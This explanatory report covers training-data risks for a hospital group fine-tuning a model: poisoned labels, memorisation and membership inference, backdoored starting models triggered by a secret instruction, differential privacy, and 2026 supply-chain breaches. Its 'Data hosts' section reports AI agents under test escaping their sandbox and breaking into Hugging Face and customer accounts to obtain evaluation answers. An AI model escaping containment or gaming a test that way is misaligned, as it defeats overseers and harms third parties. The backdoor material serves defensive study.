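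Duplicate labelling works well against random slips. If two people each mislabel 5% of reports independently, they will disagree on 9.5% of them, and a radiologist can settle those. They will agree on a wrong label for only 0.25%. But if the instructions wrongly describe a finding as routine, both people will make the same mistake, and comparing their labels won't reveal it. The model may learn this error as thoroughly as a deliberate backdoor. Duplicate labelling would also miss a clean-label attack. It would also require a second vendor to see the patients' reports.

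Missing records are harder to notice than wrong ones. Suppose management leaves out a clinic that handles 5% of the hospital group's patients. The model might sort 95% of reports correctly at the other clinics but only 60% at this one. Its true accuracy would be

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%

The test reports come from the same incomplete archive, so the group would measure 95% accuracy. Even the correct average would look acceptable, although patients at the missing clinic would face eight times the error rate. Filters and duplicate labels can't help, because they apply only to the records that arrived. The group could compare the number of reports from each clinic with the number of scans in its appointment system, and then measure accuracy for each clinic separately.

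### Source records and signatures

If the supplier signs a dataset, the hospital group can check whether anyone has changed the file since, such as an outsider altering labels in storage or during delivery. Publishing a hash of each picture beside its web address would also protect against someone who buys expired addresses and replaces the pictures, because the new pictures would not match the hashes.

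A signature can't show that the labels were right when the supplier signed them. A dishonest broker can sign poisoned data, and so can an honest vendor that doesn't know an intruder or a bribed worker has already changed it. But the broker can't claim that someone else altered the file after it was signed, which makes the broker easier to hold responsible.

Source records show where each example came from, who labelled it and when, and which instructions or AI model they used. If the hospital group discovers that a worker took a bribe, it can find and recheck everything that person labelled. The accuracy of these records depends on whoever keeps them. Batzolis and colleagues warn that an attacker can alter them to disguise poisoned data, and that very detailed records can reveal sensitive information about a company's systems.

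Unlike a buyer of ready-made data, the hospital group owns the reports it sends for labelling. It can accept only the labels back and attach them to its own copies of the reports, so the vendor cannot insert a phrase. The vendor could still choose a trigger that already occurs in the reports, such as the name of a scanner. To look for this, the group's radiologists can label a few hundred reports from across its scanners and clinics and check whether the vendor's labels differ from theirs more often for any one scanner or clinic.

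## What can a data owner lose through the trained model?

The hospital group can lose patient data even if nobody breaks into its cloud account or reads the reports during training. Training leaves traces of the reports in the model's weights, and anyone who can query the finished model or has a copy of it may be able to recover some of the reports.

A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct that data by examining the model in any way. Extraction means getting the model to produce the data in its answers, which gives the attacker text they did not have. Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record, which the attacker already has or can guess, was in the training set.

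A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and each training step raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Over many different texts, this mostly teaches the model grammar and general knowledge, but the model can also memorise a passage that appears repeatedly.

### Getting the text back out

A common test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and asks how likely it is to continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

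p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a 90% probability, the probability p of generating the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so an attacker would need roughly 200 attempts. For text the model has not memorised, many of the token probabilities are far smaller, and their product is practically zero.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 200 books and 14 models, moving through each book ten characters at a time. They counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%. To check for false positives, they also tested books published after the models were trained. In one such novel, p was at least a trillion times below the threshold for every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

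Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in the whole collection the books came from, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages it would complete correctly at least half the time covered 43% of the first Harry Potter novel, compared with 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel whose author was suing Meta. Cooper and colleagues then gave the model the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output. With a little help at the chapter breaks, it reproduced the 304-page Harry Potter book almost word for word.

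A low average can therefore hide the complete loss of a particular document. Famous books are probably at special risk because the web contains many copies of them. A radiology report ought to be safer, but doctors often paste text from one note into the next, so the training data may repeat the same private details many times.

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tested a case much closer to the hospital group's. The researchers took an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters and trained it for three passes on 378,035 notes from family doctors. They asked it to write notes about particular patients and varied how much the attacker knew.

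An attacker who knew only a patient's age, gender, marital status, job and number of children learned almost nothing. But when the attacker knew what an appointment reminder contains (the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor's name and the location), the model's generated note included at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real notes in 95.9% of cases. These generated notes drew on an average of 2.8 different real notes.

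The model also revealed diagnoses. Ronaghi and colleagues measured this by the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With the appointment details, the AUC was 0.91 for a past abortion and 0.82 for HIV, counting only notes that mentioned the condition. The AUC for HIV was 0.32 higher than for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so age and sex alone do not explain the result.

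The harm is smaller than the amount of copied text suggests. About 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have, and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes. The experiment's conditions were also worse for privacy than those of most real projects, because the notes still contained names and every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis.

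If the hospital group's model can answer only "urgent" or "routine", outsiders can't make it reproduce a report, but a model that writes summaries is more exposed. A thief who has copied the adapter can ask for any text, without the reporting software's limits. Removing names before training makes it harder to ask about a particular patient, but Ronaghi and colleagues warn that details such as job, region and family history can still identify people.

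### Was this record in the training set?

Someone who already has a patient's report learns little from confirming that a general radiology model was trained on it. But if a model was trained only on patients with HIV, confirming that a patient's report was in the training data would reveal the diagnosis. Data owners can also use this technique, called membership inference, to look for evidence that somebody trained on their data without permission.

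The simplest attack checks how well the model predicts the record. This is unreliable because some reports are easy for any model to predict, such as a chest X-ray with no findings. Stronger attacks train many reference models, some with the record and some without, and calculate

score = (probability of this prediction error if the record was in the training set) / (probability if it was not)

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether membership inference attacks fail on language models because the attacks are too weak or because there is little membership information to find. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models in each main attack. When a model saw a suitably large dataset once, as is common in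 pre-training, the AUC always stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model.

Training on the same data repeatedly made the attack more successful. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. This raises the risk for fine-tuning, which usually makes several passes over a small dataset.

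Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the records that the attack had correctly identified as training data for a model trained for one pass. Even the easiest record would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore learn that a record was used in training even when extracting it is impractical.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack on fine-tuned models that takes much less computation and doesn't require the attacker to train reference models. It uses only the places in a record where the fine-tuned model's best guess for the next token is wrong. If the model was trained on the record, the correct token at those places has usually become more likely than it was in the starting model, though still not the most likely. The attack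 adds up the increases in the correct tokens' log probabilities, adds up the decreases separately, and divides one total by the other. The attacker needs the starting model, which anyone can download in the hospital group's case, and access to the probabilities behind the fine-tuned model's answers.

In the main comparison, the researchers trained models on 10,000 short news texts and tested how well the attack could tell these apart from 10,000 others. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, the attack found 99.0% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. When they trained only an adapter of width 16, it found 17.6%. On a different news collection, it found 46.7% despite the adapter, so an adapter helps, but how much is hard to predict.

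*Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar benefit in diffusion language models, where the attack's AUC fell from 0.850 to 0.528. A wider adapter gave less protection. Shorter training also helps. In a fully fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ilić and colleagues found 54.1% of the training texts after one pass and 90.2% after three.

### What a positive result proves

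In these experiments, half the records in each test set come from the training data. A real attacker may have a pool of records with a much smaller share from the training data. Suppose an attacker has 1,000,000 candidate records, of which 10,000 were in the training set. The table applies Ilić and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter model to this case, along with a hypothetical attack that correctly classifies 90% of members and 90% of non-members.

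| Attack | Training records flagged | Other records flagged | Chance that a flagged record was in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, 90% accurate | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
| Adapter, 1% false alarms | 1,760 | 9,900 | 15% |
| Adapter, 0.1% false alarms | 430 | 990 | 30% |
| Full fine-tuning, 1% false alarms | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| Full fine-tuning, 0.1% false alarms | 9,810 | 990 | 91% |

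An attack that is right 90% of the time would be wrong here about eleven of every twelve patients it flagged. Non-members outnumber members by 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

Average accuracy can also hide the harm an attack does. An attack that recognises 1% of the training records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest is right barely more than half the time, yet 100 of the 10,000 patients have lost their privacy. For both reasons, researchers now report how many members an attack finds at a very low false-alarm rate, a practice that Ilić and colleagues trace to 2022 work by Carlini and colleagues.

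The same caution applies to the HIV result. Whenever Ronaghi and colleagues' model revealed HIV from appointment details, it was right. But 45.5% of the 200 patients in that test had HIV, compared with 0.99% of the patients in the training data. The test included only about 109 patients without HIV, so a false-alarm rate as high as 2.7% could have gone unnoticed. At that rate, if the model revealed the diagnosis for, say, 30% of the patients who had HIV, only one in ten of the patients it identified as having HIV in the full training group would really have it. The true false-alarm rate may be much lower, which would make the model's answers more credible, but the test is too small to establish that.

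### A starting model built to collect data

So far the starting model has been honest and has leaked by accident. A dishonest model provider can design it to leak.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that altered weights can capture individual fine-tuning examples. Their method relies on a simple fact about training. Suppose a unit in the network computes w·x + b from an input x and then passes the result on if it is positive. When one example activates the unit, the training step changes w and b by amounts Δw and Δb, and

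Δw / Δb = x

The change in the weights therefore contains an exact copy of the input. Thousands of later training steps normally make it unrecognizable. Feng and Tramèr designed units that react to very few examples and shut off after the first, so the copy remains until the end of training.

The attacker needs to control the weights only once, before the hospital group downloads them, and to have a rough idea of what the data will look like. Unlike an attacker who watches the updates when several parties train together, they don't need to see any of the training, or the data itself. With access to the finished weights, Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from image and text models, including some questions almost word for word. With only the ability to send queries, they could tell with 100% accuracy whether one record, chosen in advance, had been in the training set, but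 they could reconstruct whole inputs only from simple models.

This attack would be awkward to use against the hospital group. A unit switches off properly only if the model gets the captured example wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 1/C for C possible labels. With two labels, about half the units would fail, and failed units can ruin the model's performance. Feng and Tramèr also tested the attack only on full fine-tuning, whereas the group trains an adapter.

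*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that also works on adapters and needs only query access. Before release, the provider trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. After someone else fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat questions from their fine-tuning data.

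The researchers tested the backdoor on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. They recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word without knowing anything about the dataset, and 94.9% when they knew the first word of every question. On one 7-billion-parameter model, they recovered 39.6% with the backdoor and 9.1% without it, so a starting model without a backdoor can also leak fine-tuning data.

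No defence that Zhang and colleagues tried was satisfactory. A developer can ask the model to repeat its training data and check whether it does so suspiciously well, but this fails if the secret instruction is meaningless text that nobody would guess. Training for longer can make the leak worse.

Their explanation suggests a precaution. The attack depends on the developer training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which several popular software tools do by default. The hospital group's "questions" are the patients' reports, so if the group counts only errors in the labels or summaries, the model is not directly trained to reproduce the reports. This adds no expense, but it would not stop Feng and Tramèr's method, which captures whatever passes through the unit. Zhang and colleagues' attack also takes many queries. They collected 2,000 answers for each opening word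 they tried, so 50 opening words would require 100,000 answers, which a hospital should notice in its logs.

*Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) showed that a doctored starting model can make membership inference on the later fine-tuning data much more successful. The danger can also come from program code that accompanies the weights. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that such code, when malicious, could make a model memorise passwords and similar secrets even when the training machine had no outside connection. Storing the weights in a numbers-only format does not help, because the code is in a separate file. The group can avoid this risk by choosing a model that runs on standard, widely reviewed software and refusing any code that comes with the download.

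### Differential privacy

All these attacks look for the effect of particular records on the finished model. Differential privacy limits that effect by adding randomness to the training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one record is missing from D′. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible finished models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

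In words, one record does not make any outcome much more likely. The number ε (epsilon) limits this increase, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) allows for cases where that limit fails, and developers set it close to zero.

The formula limits what any attacker can learn, including by methods nobody has invented yet. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a patient's report was or wasn't in the training set, so the odds are 1 to 1. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. If ε is 2, the odds rise to at most 7.39 to 1, and the attacker can be at most

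7.39 / (7.39 + 1) ≈ 88% certain

The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. The last column shows an attacker who starts out thinking there is only a 1% chance.

| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Most certainty, starting from 50% | Most certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

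To achieve this, the developer changes the training step in two ways. The program computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example and, if it is longer than a limit C, shortens it to that length. This is called clipping, and it stops any one example from having an unusually large effect. The program then adds random noise in proportion to C, which hides the effect that remains:

w′ = w − (η / n) × (sum of the clipped gradients + noise)

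Here n is the expected number of examples in the batch. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size, so it matters less when the developer averages over many examples. Large datasets are therefore much easier to protect than small ones.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model of the same name that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. It has 1 billion parameters, and in October 2025 it was the largest open-weight model trained this way. Google used ε = 2 and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. The hospital group has far fewer reports than that. The researchers tested about a million passages of training text and found no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy showed some.

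VaultGemma's privacy protection greatly reduced its quality. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 51.8, compared with 71.3 for the ordinary model. Google says VaultGemma's overall quality is about the same as that of ordinary models from five years earlier.

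The guarantee also covers only individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Google counted repeated sequences separately, although some documents could appear up to seven times. When k records concern the same person, the limit on the odds grows from e^ε to e^(kε). With ε = 2, a patient with five reports has a limit of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. The hospital group would need to count all of a patient's reports as one record, which requires more noise. Copied text makes this especially important. Among the private passages that Ronaghi and colleagues' model reproduced, 37.5% occurred in more than one of the patient's notes.

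Starting from VaultGemma would not protect the hospital's patients, because its privacy guarantee covers only the text Google trained it on. The group would have to fine-tune with differential privacy as well. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured how much this reduces quality for several models. For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, four quality scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.995 after ordinary fine-tuning and from 0.79 to 0.96 after private fine-tuning with ε = 3. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters lost much more, with one score falling from 0.946 to 0.442.

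For Gemma 2, raising ε from 3 to 8 recovered almost none of the loss. The lowest score, for example, rose only from 0.789 to 0.796. Yet the attacker's odds could then grow by a factor of nearly 3,000 instead of 20. If this holds for the hospital group's model, a loose guarantee would give up much of the protection for little improvement in performance, since most of the loss occurs at any useful level of privacy.

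Some developers accept a large ε because real attacks usually achieve much less than the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr found that this is unsafe when the starting model comes from an untrustworthy source. They built image models in which only the target record affected a known part of the weights, and their attack came close to the limit. They specifically call values of ε above 8, which companies have used, insecure in that situation.

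### What the owner cannot take back

If a patient asks the hospital group to delete a report, removing the file does not remove its effect on the weights. The only certain method is to return to a version of the model from before it was trained on the report and repeat the training without it. For a large pre-trained model, this can take as much computation as the original training. The hospital group has less to retrain because its training on patient data changed only the adapter. It can delete the adapter and its checkpoints, then train a new one from the untouched starting model. It loses this advantage if it merges the adapter into the main weights and keeps training the result.

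Retraining an adapter without a report creates its own privacy risk if someone has kept the old version. Ilić and colleagues' attack compares a model before and after training on a record, and comparing the old and new adapters in a similar way might show which report was left out.

Machine unlearning methods try to remove data by adjusting a model's existing weights, which takes less computation than repeating the training. It is hard to show that the data is gone, because a model can retain a text that it no longer produces. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found this with the largest version of Llama 3.1. The raw model readily reproduced parts of well-known books, while the version trained as an assistant hardly did. But fine-tuning the assistant on novels by Haruki Murakami brought back most of the memorised text, including text from books by other authors. In another test, fine-tuning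 on Virginia Woolf's novels also brought back passages from *The Handmaid's Tale*, whereas fine-tuning on computer-generated stories had little effect.

These results show that asking the model for the text is too weak a test of unlearning, and that testers should also fine-tune the model and ask again. They don't prove that unlearning fails, because assistant training is not meant to delete anything. Keeping the weights private does not prevent this kind of extraction if customers can fine-tune the model. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and got it to produce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. If the hospital group let partner hospitals fine-tune its model further, those hospitals could extract reports that the original version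 never output.

A data owner can't control copies of a model that others have downloaded. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face about 105,000 times in May 2025, and Cooper and colleagues estimate at least a million downloads since its release. They note that a court could order the destruction of a model that contains copyrighted books, but nobody could be sure of finding every copy. Other developers may also have fine-tuned the model and published their versions, each of which can contain the same memorised text. According to Google's researchers, later fine-tuning with differential privacy protects only the new data and doesn't erase what the model has already learned.

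The hospital group therefore has to make its most important decisions before training. It can leave out reports that the model doesn't need, remove duplicated text and names, and record which reports go into each adapter. Without that record, it could not tell which adapters to delete when a patient withdraws consent.

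## What has gone wrong in practice?

A breach at Fireworks AI in October 2026 shows how an intruder who gets into one party's systems can reach several others. Fireworks is a specialised cloud provider that runs open-weight models for other companies and lets them train their own. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). When it raised money in July, Fireworks (2026) named Uber and Shopify among the companies that train and run custom models on its platform.

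### Two break-ins at Fireworks

On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and customers had stored keys and tokens there so their jobs could log in to other services. In its first notice, Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the prompts and answers of running models).

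The second break-in came through another cloud provider, which hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Criminals attacked that provider on October 23, and the next day an intruder used it to reach the machines and run an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. A company checking Fireworks' security before signing a contract would therefore have had to ask who hosted its development machines and what customer data was on them.

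Fireworks hired the security firm Palo Alto Networks to investigate and published a fuller account on November 9. The intruder had accessed account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks did not store payment card numbers, so none were exposed. It still had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the update.

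Published accounts differ on which break-in exposed the datasets. Claims Journal attributes the loss to the early October break-in, while Greig mentions the datasets right after the second. If the datasets were taken in early October, Fireworks missed a theft that had probably already happened when it published its first notice. If they were taken in the second break-in, the notice may have been correct at the time. Either way, a customer who took "no evidence" to mean "no access" and stopped worrying would have been wrong a month later.

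"Incomplete" weights could also mean either part of a file, which would probably be useless to the intruder, or a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, which may be a working model. A checkpoint from near the end of training could be almost as good as the finished version.

The breach also inconvenienced customers whose data was not affected. According to 杨, Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for batch jobs and some kinds of training, and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment.

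| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks finds misuse of its internal credentials |
| October 7 | An intruder uses a provider's credentials to reach Uber's data |
| October 9 | Fireworks publishes its first notice; Uber learns of the compromise and cuts its connections |
| October 23 | Criminals attack a cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' development machines |
| October 24 | An intruder reaches those machines |
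| October 29 | A tampered extension appears in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours |
| November 2 | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders reached a small set of its data |
| November 6 | Fireworks tells Notion that the data may include customers' data |
| November 9 | Fireworks reports access to datasets and incomplete weights |
| November 10 | Uber notifies state attorneys general |
| November 13 | Cursor publishes its account of the attack |

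### How it reached Uber, Notion and Cursor

Uber lost the most sensitive personal data. Intruders took images of driver's licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The breach affected 149,346 people in the United States, according to state filings cited in Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026). Uber did not name the provider in its notice, but the news site TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Uber said it had found no misuse of the data.

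Uber had created the storage for the provider's work, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026). Uber's security systems raised no alert because the intruders logged in with valid credentials. Uber said those credentials did not open any of its other systems, so keeping the provider in a separate storage area limited the damage. But separation does not protect the data inside a storage area from someone with valid credentials for it. The public accounts do not show whether Uber was using the licence images to train a model, to test one or for something else.

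Notion, which makes note and document software, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to sort conversations for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion first heard about the problem on November 2, 27 days after Fireworks discovered the first break-in and nine days after the second (Notion, 2026). At that point, the affected data seemed to be synthetic test data with no customer data in it. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks the next morning and deleted all its data there the day after.

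On November 6, Fireworks told Notion that intruders might have reached customer data after all. Two days later, Notion received the final set of data, which contained transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant. Most had no label showing who wrote them or which company they came from, but removing the labels helps only if the text itself doesn't identify anyone. Notion says the incident affected less than 1% of workspaces. It advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a conversation.

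Deleting the data on November 4 could protect it from later theft, but it couldn't retrieve any copy already taken. By then Notion also depended on Fireworks to tell it what had been taken. If the hospital group kept its own list of every file it sent to a provider, it could start warning patients without waiting for the provider to finish its investigation.

The attack on Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, went furthest beyond the original data. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area holding traces, which are records of what coding agents did for users. The traces came mostly from 2025, and Cursor had permission to use them for training. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company describes what happened next:

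1. The attacker obtained the key and copied traces from the storage area.
2. A few traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into some of Cursor's business software and found archived source code, support emails and more credentials.
4. With one of the stolen credentials, the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for programmers, into the store from which Cursor's users download extensions.

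Up to 5,000 users may have received the altered extension. Fewer than 0.05% of users without Cursor's privacy mode on had traces exposed, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. Cursor says the attacker did not reach its production systems or its app's code.

Fireworks' key gave read-only access to the traces, so the attacker couldn't use it to add poisoned examples to Cursor's training data. But reading the traces was enough to turn a leak of confidential data into an attack on integrity, through a series of steps that ended with altered software on other people's computers. Searching for passwords before sharing the traces would probably have stopped the attack at the second step, and it would also have kept a model from memorising those passwords.

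Cursor has since extended its network restrictions so that a key it gives a supplier works only from locations where the supplier should be using it. This defence is much weaker against a thief who is already inside the supplier's network, as the October 24 intruder was.

### Was it one intrusion?

The dates are consistent with one intruder stealing Fireworks' credentials and using them against Uber, Notion and Cursor in turn. But David, a security engineer who compared the companies' statements, notes that none of them confirms this. Fireworks has not said how its internal credentials leaked.

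Uber's case fits the first break-in best, because the intruder reached Uber's data one day after Fireworks noticed the misuse. Cursor doesn't say when its traces were copied, so they could have been taken in either break-in. Notion's data could also have been taken in either one. Fireworks told Notion only after the second break-in, but investigators were still discovering what the first had exposed.

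It is also unclear whether the same people carried out both break-ins. Fireworks says evidence links the early October break-in to a known criminal group. Its description of the second refers to "the unauthorized third party", which suggests the same people, and 杨 treats the two as stages of one attack. But Claims Journal reports that Fireworks did not say who was responsible for the second. Even if credentials were stolen only once, several groups could have used them, because criminals sell stolen access to one another.

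### Stolen access to models

The group linked to Fireworks makes money from LLMjacking. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes this as hijacking a company's access to AI models and reselling it. A thief steals a key that lets a company's programs use a paid model. A reseller then sets up a gateway, a server that forwards other people's requests with the stolen key attached. The buyers pay the reseller, and the AI company bills the victim for the usage.

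The thieves steal computing time, a target the 2020 map barely covers. Computing time is valuable because processing power for AI is scarce and expensive. Unit 42 adds that many services let a customer's use grow without limit by default, so the bill can become very large before anyone notices. Greig reports that Google's security researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. If the hospital group normally spent $200 a day on models, a thief running up $100,000 a day would use 500 days' budget in one day. A spending cap would limit the loss, but the group's own jobs would also stop once the thief reached the cap.

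According to the same researchers, some criminal groups now concentrate on breaking in and leave the selling to others. This makes any company that stores many customers' keys an attractive target, even if its own data is worth little. Braintrust, a startup whose software monitors AI applications, stored such keys. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company discovered that someone had broken into one of its AWS accounts, which may have exposed the secrets that connected its customers to their models. Braintrust told customers to replace their keys.

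A criminal who breaks in to find model keys can also copy a data owner's datasets while inside, and the Fireworks investigation found that both had been exposed. The hospital group therefore can't assume that its radiology reports are safe just because LLMjackers don't want them.

### Data vendors that serve rivals

Mercor is a data provider that hires specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade training examples. Its customers include several leading AI laboratories that compete with one another. In March 2026, attackers published altered versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that lets programs use many companies' models through one interface. Programs that use LiteLLM usually hold the access keys for those models, and the altered versions collected keys and passwords from the machines they were installed on. Mercor confirmed at the end of the month that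 the attack had affected it.

Nobody had to attack Mercor directly. The change came through LiteLLM's usual distribution channel, and developers tend to install new versions of free libraries automatically. Pinning LiteLLM to a version that someone had already checked would have prevented this, but it would also have delayed real security fixes.

A criminal group claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, a claim Mercor did not confirm. The amount is technically plausible, since copying 4 terabytes takes about nine hours at 1 gigabit per second. But people selling stolen data have a reason to exaggerate. Size is also a poor measure of the data's value, because video recordings of job interviews take up far more space than the instructions for a secret training project.

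Meta paused its work with Mercor while it looked into the breach, and contractors who feared for their personal data began to sue Mercor in April. The laboratories were probably more worried about their own plans being exposed. The tasks a laboratory orders and its rules for grading answers show which skills it is trying to teach its next model, and how. These are the kind of algorithmic insights that RAND considers harder to contain than weights. A vendor that works for several laboratories holds such material from all of them, so one thief could take it all at once.

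A rival can cause the same worry without breaking in, by buying a stake in a shared data provider. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest data-labelling companies, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Scale also labelled data for Google and OpenAI. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI said it was winding down its work with Scale.

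Scale said that it remained independent and would not share its customers' confidential information with Meta. There is no public evidence that it did, and a minority shareholder has no automatic right to read customers' files. But Wang and the colleagues who followed him to Meta already knew a lot about what Scale's customers had been ordering. A contract can forbid people to disclose such knowledge, but proving that someone has used it to make a decision is very hard.

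The laboratories' response was sensible, but the work had to go elsewhere, and Mercor was among the vendors that grew after the split. Customers who left Scale to keep their plans from one rival may therefore have helped build up the collection of secrets that attackers reached nine months later. The hospital group doesn't compete with anyone on AI, but it should still find out who owns its labelling vendor. If an insurance company owned the vendor, for example, it would have an interest in patients' reports that the group might not expect.

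### Data hosts

Two incidents in July 2026 affected companies that store data or run code for many AI developers. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models. They were apparently trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Fortune (2026). Test data needs protection because an evaluation is worthless if the model can see the answers, but it is easy to overlook because nobody trains on it.

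Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intrusion had given access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, public datasets or Spaces (small applications that users run on the site).

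The finding on tampering matters more to the hospital group because its starting model comes from such a host. Someone who can replace a popular model file can affect everyone who downloads it afterwards. The credentials are a greater concern than the internal datasets because a credential with permission to change files could allow such a replacement. The group can compare the hash of its download with one the model provider publishes elsewhere.

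The agents also used computing sandboxes belonging to a customer of Modal, which rents out machines for running code. The customer had left its own service open to anyone on the internet. Modal told Fortune that its platform had not been compromised "in any way". Modal's isolation between customers apparently worked, unlike the containers that researchers escaped from in the laboratory, but it could not protect a customer that had exposed its own service. OpenAI said its agents had got into four accounts in all.

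### How common are such incidents?

The table lists the disclosed cases. The stage is the point in the making or use of a model where the exposed asset belongs.

| Case | Entry point | Asset reached or at risk | Stage | Party harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, first break-in | Fireworks' internal credentials | Customers' keys and tokens, account data | Testing | Fireworks and its customers |
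| Fireworks, second break-in | Cloud provider hosting its development machines | Files with customer data | Development | Fireworks and its customers |
| Uber | Provider's valid credentials | Driver's licence images and details | Unknown | Uber and 149,346 people |
| Notion | Fireworks' systems | Conversations with an AI assistant | Deployment and feedback | Notion's customers |
| Cursor | Key issued to Fireworks | Traces for training, then internal credentials | Data sourcing, then software distribution | Cursor and its users |
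| Braintrust | One of its AWS accounts | Customers' keys to models | Deployment | Braintrust's customers |
| Mercor | Altered LiteLLM package | Contractors' data, perhaps laboratories' plans | Labelling | Contractors and laboratories |
| Hugging Face | Intrusion by OpenAI's agents | Internal datasets and credentials | Storage and testing | Hugging Face |
| Modal customer | Customer's own open service | Computing time | Deployment | The customer |
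| Scale AI | None, a rival bought a large stake | Laboratories' labelling instructions | Labelling | Rival laboratories and Scale |

The number of rows is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. Half of them involve Fireworks, so they are not independent cases. Companies also have to report only some kinds of loss. Uber notified the authorities about stolen licence numbers, but a company that loses an adapter or a set of labelling instructions may have no duty to tell the public.

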